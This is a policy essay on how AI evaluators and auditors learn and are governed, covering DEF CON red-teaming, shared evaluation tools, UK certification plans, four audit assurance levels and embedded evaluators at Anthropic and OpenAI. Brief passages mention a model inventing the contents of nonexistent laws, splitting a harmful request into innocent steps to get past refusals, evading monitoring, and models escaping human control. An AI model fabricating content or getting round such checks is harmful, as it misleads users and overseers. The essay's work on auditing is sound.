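CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes how the winner of the prize for best single report learned from an organiser and a judge. The winner did not understand at first how a flaw differed from a one-off vulnerability, and asked an organiser, who explained and suggested two things to read. The winner then asked OLMo to summarise laws that did not exist, and it made up their contents. A judge replied that the report had great potential but needed 20 different prompts instead of eight. The developers added a warning about professional advice to the documentation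 in response to the finished report.

These two accounts suggest that people can learn quickly from feedback on their own work. But both participants were prizewinners, and nobody tested how much the others learned. The judges sent most reports back at the first stage of review. McGregor and colleagues think that published examples of good reports would have helped, and that the event would have failed without judges there to talk to people.

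The prizes also confirmed the Xerox technicians' worry about payment. The judges introduced a $50 reward for interesting single prompts to keep people motivated, but they received so many easily produced attacks of one kind that they stopped paying $50 for those at the end of the first day. However, they believed the security engineer would have given up without the rewards.

### Shared tests, tools and apprenticeships

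National AI institutes learn from one another by running the same tests. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the International Network's first joint exercise, on Meta's model Llama 3.1. They found that small differences in method could change the results, so an institute working alone could easily mistake an effect of its set-up for a property of the model. In a later exercise, institutes tested models in ten languages and compared grading by AI models with grading by human reviewers.

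The institutes also meet in person. In Seoul in July 2026, members demonstrated their tools and discussed problems they had run into when testing AI agents, according to UK AISI. France's institute published advice for evaluators with little time or money. It recommends first settling which decision the test will inform and what result would change that decision, then running a quick test to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

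Shared software lets evaluators learn from colleagues they have never met. UK AISI's free program Inspect gives them a common way to write tests and record inputs, results and settings. METR published a common format for tasks in 2024 so that one organisation could run another's tests. Microsoft has released its red-teaming tool PyRIT. A newcomer can read an expert's test, run it, change one part and see how the results change. But the code seldom shows which designs the expert tried and rejected. The repair tips in Xerox's Eureka database similarly left out the technicians' false leads.

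The same format can help judges. At DEF CON in 2024, the organisers' software logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide attempts where the model behaved well.

Fellowships come closest to traditional apprenticeship. MATS, a research training programme, pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers for about three months. ARENA, a short course in London, has participants design an evaluation and run it with Inspect. Such programmes are selective, so their graduates' success in finding good jobs does not show how much they learned from the training.

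### Secrets, sponsors and closed doors

Confidentiality is probably the biggest obstacle to sharing what evaluators learn. An evaluator who finds a new failure in an unreleased model may have signed an agreement not to discuss it, and rival companies have little reason to help each other. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop that year where the head of Microsoft's AI red team hoped that industry researchers would share more of their techniques. Another speaker warned that outside auditors lacked protection against retaliation.

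Attack details and some test questions have to stay secret, but evaluators can often leave these out and still describe their method. Someone could explain how an odd pattern in the transcripts led to a discovery without naming the client or printing the prompts. It would also help to follow the Bangalore testers' rule of agreeing, before the work starts, on what the group may publish.

Small groups can also easily shut out outsiders. The Workshop on Teaching Software Testing (*WTST 2012*) charged no fee but admitted people by invitation and expected to accept about 15. A small meeting allows proper discussion, but if employers come to rely on attendees' recommendations, an able evaluator who doesn't know any attendees may not get work. An exam at least gives people without connections a chance to qualify. Organisers could reserve places for newcomers, as in London, and publish summaries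 of their discussions.

Sponsors influence what communities learn. MATS has depended heavily on Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), so a change in that foundation's priorities could reduce the number of trainees. Developers also have power because they supply the models. At DEF CON in 2024, members of OLMo's own safety programme helped decide what counted as a flaw. They seem to have treated participants generously, but a less open company could reward only findings that were cheap to fix. *Re-Embedding Situatedness* argues more broadly that managers adopted the idea of communities of practice to serve company goals and overlooked Lave and Wenger's interest in power. Xerox's plan to use the radios to cut jobs is an example.

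Low-paid raters often have no community to join and no paid time to discuss difficult answers. This wastes knowledge, since they may read more outputs than anyone else. Xerox's technicians also ranked near the bottom of their company, yet they knew about faults that its engineers had missed. Xerox never reduced their other work while they wrote and checked tips. An AI company could do better by paying raters to meet and crediting them by name for what they notice.

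### Shared blind spots and bad work

People who learn from one another tend to miss the same things. Most participants at DEF CON in 2024 tried to get past the model's safety filters, and few looked for harmless answers that contradicted the documentation. On the second day the organisers required reports in English because the judges struggled with other languages, so the event could reveal little about failures in Korean or Japanese. Rumman Chowdhury, who helped organise the 2023 event, argues in ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* that public exercises bring in a wider range of views than a typical professional red team. This is plausible, but a crowd may still share one profession's habits, as the 2024 event shows.

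Shared tools can spread a mistake to every team that uses them. Suppose five teams each have a 10% chance of missing a certain fault. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it one time in 100,000. If they all use the same AI grader and its errors cause the 10% miss rate, they will all miss it one time in ten. Teams can share a format for recording results and still use different graders and questions.

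An informal community also has little power over members who do bad work. McGregor and colleagues found several reports whose data did not support their arguments. They said that in a commercial programme they would block people who submitted such reports, and they favoured a system that tracks each person's record. Such a system protects the platform that runs it, but a hospital that hires the same evaluator privately may never see the record. Only an association or a regulator can impose a penalty that follows someone from job to job.

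### Mixing courses with conversation

Xerox's technicians learned from formal training as well as from stories. They all attended the company's training school, and they valued its circuit diagrams, which showed how a machine's parts affected one another. They objected to instructions that specified what to replace without explaining why.

AI evaluators could divide their learning in a similar way. A course can teach statistics, test design and how a chatbot's model and search system work together. Supervised audits can then give trainees practice at judging unfamiliar answers, and peer workshops can cover failures too new for any syllabus. Evaluators could write up recurring cases as short tips for colleagues to check, with a link to the full story, including how the author found the fault.

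Somebody would also have to add what evaluators learned to the formal standards and courses. Xerox had no formal process for adding Eureka's tips to its manuals, so the manuals did not benefit from the technicians' discoveries. A standards committee or course provider could review evaluators' tips every year, adopt those that had held up in practice, and remove advice that no longer worked.

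## Who should govern AI auditors?

Someone has to decide who may audit AI systems, check the auditors' work, and remove those who do it badly. A professional body, an independent inspector, a government or the AI companies could each do these jobs. The companies now have most of the power because they choose which evaluators may see their unreleased models. Britain is taking early steps toward creating a profession, while other proposals would give the power to an inspector like the PCAOB, which oversees American financial auditors.

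### Certify people, processes or firms?

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: certifying or registering individuals, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting the firms that employ them. Depending on the approach, a pharmacy that wanted its chatbot audited could look for a certified or registered auditor, a certified method of testing the chatbot's advice on doses, or an accredited firm.

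Certified processes would make audits more consistent, but certification is slow. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, approval takes six months to a year on average, and many companies have opted out because of the cost. A chatbot could change several times while its auditor waited for a certificate. The government also feared that certifying a method now would suggest a consensus that doesn't exist and make it harder for firms to improve the method later.

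Accrediting audit firms is difficult because they sell such different services and few suitable standards exist. The government thought the most feasible form of accreditation would examine how a firm manages its work. This has the same weakness as certifying a company's AI management under ISO 42001, because a well-run firm can still miss a wrong dose in an AI output.

The government therefore chose to start with people, and suggested certifying auditors first because auditing is more mature than most other assurance work. It cited the UK Cyber Security Council as an example, which assesses practitioners against a common standard and recognises different specialisms. But it judged that setting up a regulated industry body immediately "may be premature", because nobody had agreed which skills the work requires or where the profession's boundaries should lie.

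Research for the roadmap with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found that firms mostly train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and lack practical value. A regulator that required a qualification now would have to choose among courses that employers find inadequate.

### Britain's consortium so far

In June 2026 the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium for an initial year. BCS, the professional body formerly called the British Computer Society, leads it. The other core organisations are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Chartered Quality Institute. Two independent experts also take part.

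The consortium has five strands of work. According to BCS, the first-year results should include a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, and a list of the information that auditors need from their clients. They should also include recommendations on which data standards to adopt and how the profession might develop over the next five years. BCS thinks people will probably use a professional register to show that they follow the code.

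techUK, the trade association that leads the consortium's industry advisory group, held a meeting in September. *One year on* (2026), the meeting's programme, described the code and skills framework as still under way. The sector had no agreed skills framework and no professional body to set and uphold standards. The consortium does not seem to have published a draft of either the code or the framework by early December.

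Nobody can yet say who will admit members, inspect their work or expel them. If the register is voluntary, an auditor removed from it could keep working for any client who didn't check. The threat of removal would still be some deterrent if large buyers refused to hire unregistered auditors.

Several of the consortium's members also have a financial interest in the result. BSI sells certification, UKAS charges for accreditation, and BCS and the Chartered Quality Institute depend partly on professional memberships. BCS had called for the registration of AI assurance professionals before it took charge of the group deciding whether to recommend registration. It makes sense to involve these organisations because they know how to run a profession, but people who neither sell nor hold credentials should help decide whether they are worth requiring.

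### What four levels of audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, first addresses how much confidence an audit can justify, then who should be allowed to conduct it. The proposal covers companies whose AI systems are no more than a year behind the best. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and the table gives each level's approximate cost and the kind of conclusion it could support.

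| Level | Length and cost | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and anything the company hides |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | The auditor reproduced the company's own test results and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
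| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring equipment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they gather most of the evidence themselves, interview staff, and check that the model they test is the one customers use. At the third, they may examine any system or decision. At the fourth, they allow for the possibility that the company is trying to deceive them and has plenty of money to do it. This level might suit an agreement between the United States and China that neither side would otherwise trust.

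The levels matter because an auditor's correct finding about one system may not hold for the whole company. A developer's main model might give safe advice about medicines while a pharmacy uses a cheaper version that nobody tested. Or the auditor might test the right version, but the developer might loosen a filter the following week. Components that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. A model that refuses a harmful request might still fulfil it if a program splits the request into steps that look innocent.

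Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with large investments soon.

The levels also specify who may do the work. A single organisation can carry out an AAL-1 audit if it discloses its conflicts of interest, while AAL-2 requires accredited auditors. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must fund the audit, and an oversight body reads the unredacted reports. Governments would probably have to take part in AAL-4 audits.

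One weakness of the scheme is that access and effort are easier to verify than skill. An unskilled team could spend months inside a company, meet most of the requirements for AAL-2 and still miss that the model recommends adult doses for children. A buyer can learn from the level how much the auditors could have seen, but someone else has to check whether they understood it.

### An inspector for the auditors

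An accreditation programme would help govern AI auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic credential covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with separate endorsements in subjects such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do technical work on an audit in a limited role. This would help with the shortage of experts, as would training academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills.

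A non-profit inspector modelled on the PCAOB would then set standards, examine audits, and fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. It could also have a second team repeat an audit with the same access. Governments would approve its standards, but it could offer higher salaries than they do, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff.

The obvious danger is that the AI industry, the audit firms or a government captures the inspector. Under the proposal, much of the inspector's board would come from outside the AI and audit industries, its funding would come from several sources, and several governments would appoint and remove board members. The SEC's recent shake-up of the PCAOB supports the concern about governments. However, an international board could be slow to change its standards because it would need agreement between countries that regulate AI very differently.

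Ordinary rules on conflicts of interest are hard to apply to such a small industry. In financial auditing, a client that pays more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees usually counts as a threat to its independence. If every client paid the same, an AI audit firm would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. There may not be enough frontier developers for several specialist firms to stay under those limits.

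Many of the people best qualified to audit AI own shares in AI companies or have recently worked for them. Brundage and colleagues would ban lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members keep their shares if they disclosed them. A recent employee might be allowed to join as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task. These are reasonable compromises, though a subcontractor could do most of the work while someone with fewer financial conflicts signed the report.

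Liability also gives auditors a sound business reason to avoid the most dangerous systems, which most need auditing. An auditor paid $500,000 to assess a model with millions of users could face claims many times larger, either from people the model harmed or from a developer whose share price fell after a critical report. The proposal would create a legal safe harbour for auditors who act in good faith and follow recognised practice, drafted so that either the developer or the auditor stays liable for harm.

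The proposal deserves some scepticism because several of its authors work for evaluation organisations that would gain business from compulsory audits. But it also calls for an outside inspector with power over auditors, which goes against that commercial interest.

### What evaluators can agree among themselves

Evaluators can agree on minimum terms without a new law. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has published a standard called AEF-1 for assessments of AI companies. According to Brundage and colleagues, payment must not depend on the result, evaluators must be free to choose their methods, and they must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. The standard also addresses who did the evaluation, what it covered, and any limits on access and publication.

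An association can revise such a standard quickly, and common terms give its members some bargaining power. If one evaluator refuses to let a developer choose the tests, the developer can hire another, but it would have more trouble if every respected evaluator refused. However, an association that depends on its members' goodwill may hesitate to punish them, and a disclosure standard cannot show whether an evaluator is any good. The pharmacy would learn that its auditor was completely free to choose the questions, but not whether the auditor chose sensible ones.

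### Governments as gatekeepers

The EU AI Act gives governments more control over auditors. National authorities designate and monitor the notified bodies that assess some high-risk AI systems, and can suspend or withdraw their status. Notified bodies must be independent of the companies they assess. They normally also need liability insurance, which gives anyone injured through their negligence a better chance of compensation.

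However, under the EU AI Act, the provider of an AI system usually chooses its own notified body and pays the fees, as Gujarat's factories did with their pollution auditors. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring, providers assess their own systems without a notified body. Certificates last up to four or five years, depending on the system. A chatbot updated monthly would go through 48 versions in four years, but its provider would need a new assessment only for a substantial modification.

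The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models also allows for the shortage of experts. It calls for developers to use independent outside evaluators, but exempts those who search early and cannot find anyone qualified.

American proposals differ on how much control government should have. The VET AI Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2024, would have told NIST to write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators and created a committee to recommend criteria for certifying them. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI systems and given developers with a certificate some protection against lawsuits. That bill stalled, and another California bill, SB 53, became law that year only after legislators dropped a plan to require independent audits.

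Offering legal protection in return for certification would quickly create demand for auditors, but it would also reward developers for finding the most lenient one. Brundage and colleagues warn that broad protection in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. They prefer that governments start by requiring audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and defence.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic promised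 to rewrite a passage that would have overridden some state laws.

Not requiring a licence is more defensible than the critics' reaction might suggest, because no existing exam reliably identifies good evaluators and a compulsory one would shrink an already small field. But without some other check, a company could satisfy a testing requirement by hiring an inexperienced evaluator who is unlikely to find many problems. A law could avoid this by requiring evaluators to disclose their qualifications and letting an inspector repeat their tests.

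### Evaluators inside AI companies

While legislators argued, AI companies began making their own arrangements for outside evaluation. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR has six people in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. They can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), though Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive details.

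OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had pledged "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

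The table compares three of the agreements. The details of METR's work at Anthropic come from an assessment that ended two weeks after the October announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the size and length of that assessment, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the same information for the second project.

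| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | Six people for four months | Six weeks, starting in early December 2026 |
| Access | Internal data on released and unreleased models, and about 15 interviews | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, plus test transcripts and safety documents |
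| Redaction | Anthropic could remove any non-public information | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | METR could say whether its findings depended on removed evidence | Two reports, which can explain the effect of redactions | Results on released models only, with an explanation if restrictions affected the conclusions |

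Other conditions limit what the public will learn. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule prevents evaluators from publishing office rumours, but it gives OpenAI some control over employees' accounts that its documents don't support.

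The ban on publishing results about internal models may be a more serious limit. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise when companies use models internally, often long before release. Transluce may examine at least one such model but can't tell the public what it finds. Its full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on the findings but isn't accountable to voters.

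Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, and METR took none from Anthropic, although the AI companies supplied both with computing resources. This removes the most direct financial pressure but leaves evaluators dependent on donors and on the companies' goodwill. Other arrangements are more commercial. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it could lose work if it reported that a popular model was unsafe. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its project looks much like contract work.

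### What redaction does to an audit

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the clearest evidence on these arrangements. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

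In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. This is good evidence that an evaluator can disagree publicly with a company while working inside it, though it doesn't show what METR would do if Anthropic threatened to end the arrangement.

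Liam Byrne, the British MP who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report, but the company declined because the material was commercially sensitive. In a second letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), he requested a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that Anthropic might have reason not to publish the material, but argued that this did not justify withholding it from a committee responsible for scrutinising AI. An official inspector with a legal right to unredacted reports would not need Anthropic's permission to see it.

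### Who can remove a bad auditor?

Each arrangement puts the power to admit, inspect and expel auditors in different hands.

| Arrangement | Who admits | Who inspects | Who can expel | Who pays for audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary British register, if the consortium recommends one | The body that runs it | Undecided | The same body, but only from the register | Clients |
| Accreditation with a PCAOB-style inspector | An accreditation programme | The inspector | The inspector | Clients at lower levels, someone else at AAL-3 and above |
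| Association of evaluators | The association | Other members, if they agree to it | The association, but only from membership | Clients or donors |
| EU notified bodies | National authorities | National authorities | National authorities | The company under assessment |
| Private contracts | The AI company | Nobody independent, unless the contract allows it | The AI company, by ending access | The evaluator's donors or the AI company |

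Private contracts are the quickest to change, and they have given evaluators access that no law yet guarantees. But they also let the audited company remove an auditor who does good work. Gyges (2026) flatly answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, largely because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees.

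These ties don't prove bias, and Gyges wrote before METR published its disagreement with Anthropic. Still, the comparison with bank supervisors is misleading because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The state could protect evaluators from dismissal without employing them all. For example, a law could require the leading developers to admit a team from an approved list, and let them reject a team member only for a security risk or a conflict of interest that an arbitrator had confirmed.

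### Access first or credentials first?

Many evaluators think access and independence matter more than credentials. Even a qualified auditor who sees only the finished product cannot find a fault in an earlier version. Apollo Research says that testing just before release could not have caught several recent incidents, including one involving the AI company Hugging Face, because the problems arose much earlier in development. Apollo benefits from wider access for evaluators, but the point holds whoever does the audit. In Gujarat, the same certified firms reported more honestly when the factories no longer chose and paid them, which supports the case for independence.

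The reply is that somebody has to be given access. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face is itself in early talks to evaluate Anthropic. AI companies already screen evaluators, so in practice they award an informal credential. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in assessing frontier models and must not own shares in the company they assess. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team after checking for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

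A simple model shows why both sides have a point. For the public to learn about a fault, the auditor must have access to the system that contains it, notice it, and be free to report it. Suppose a skilled team has a 30% chance of seeing the right system, an 80% chance of noticing the fault if it does, and a 90% chance of being able to publish:

0.30 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.22

Perfect skill would raise the result only to 27%, while increasing access from 30% to 90% would raise it to 65%. But if a novice team with a 20% chance of noticing the fault had 90% access, the result would be about 16%, lower than the skilled team's result with 30% access. Based on these invented numbers, access seems to matter most while a few experienced teams do the work, and checking competence seems likely to matter more as the field expands.

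It is less clear what a credential should test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing before the science is ready, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful models might try to escape human control. An examiner could not grade answers on this topic very confidently. Cotra's argument also counts against heavy redaction, since researchers cannot develop shared standards from evidence that only one team has seen.

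A full licence would therefore be premature for evaluators of the most advanced models. An independent inspector could instead start by testing teams on planted faults and publishing their scores. A team that did well on chatbots might do badly on agents, so the inspector should state with each score what kind of system the team examined and when.
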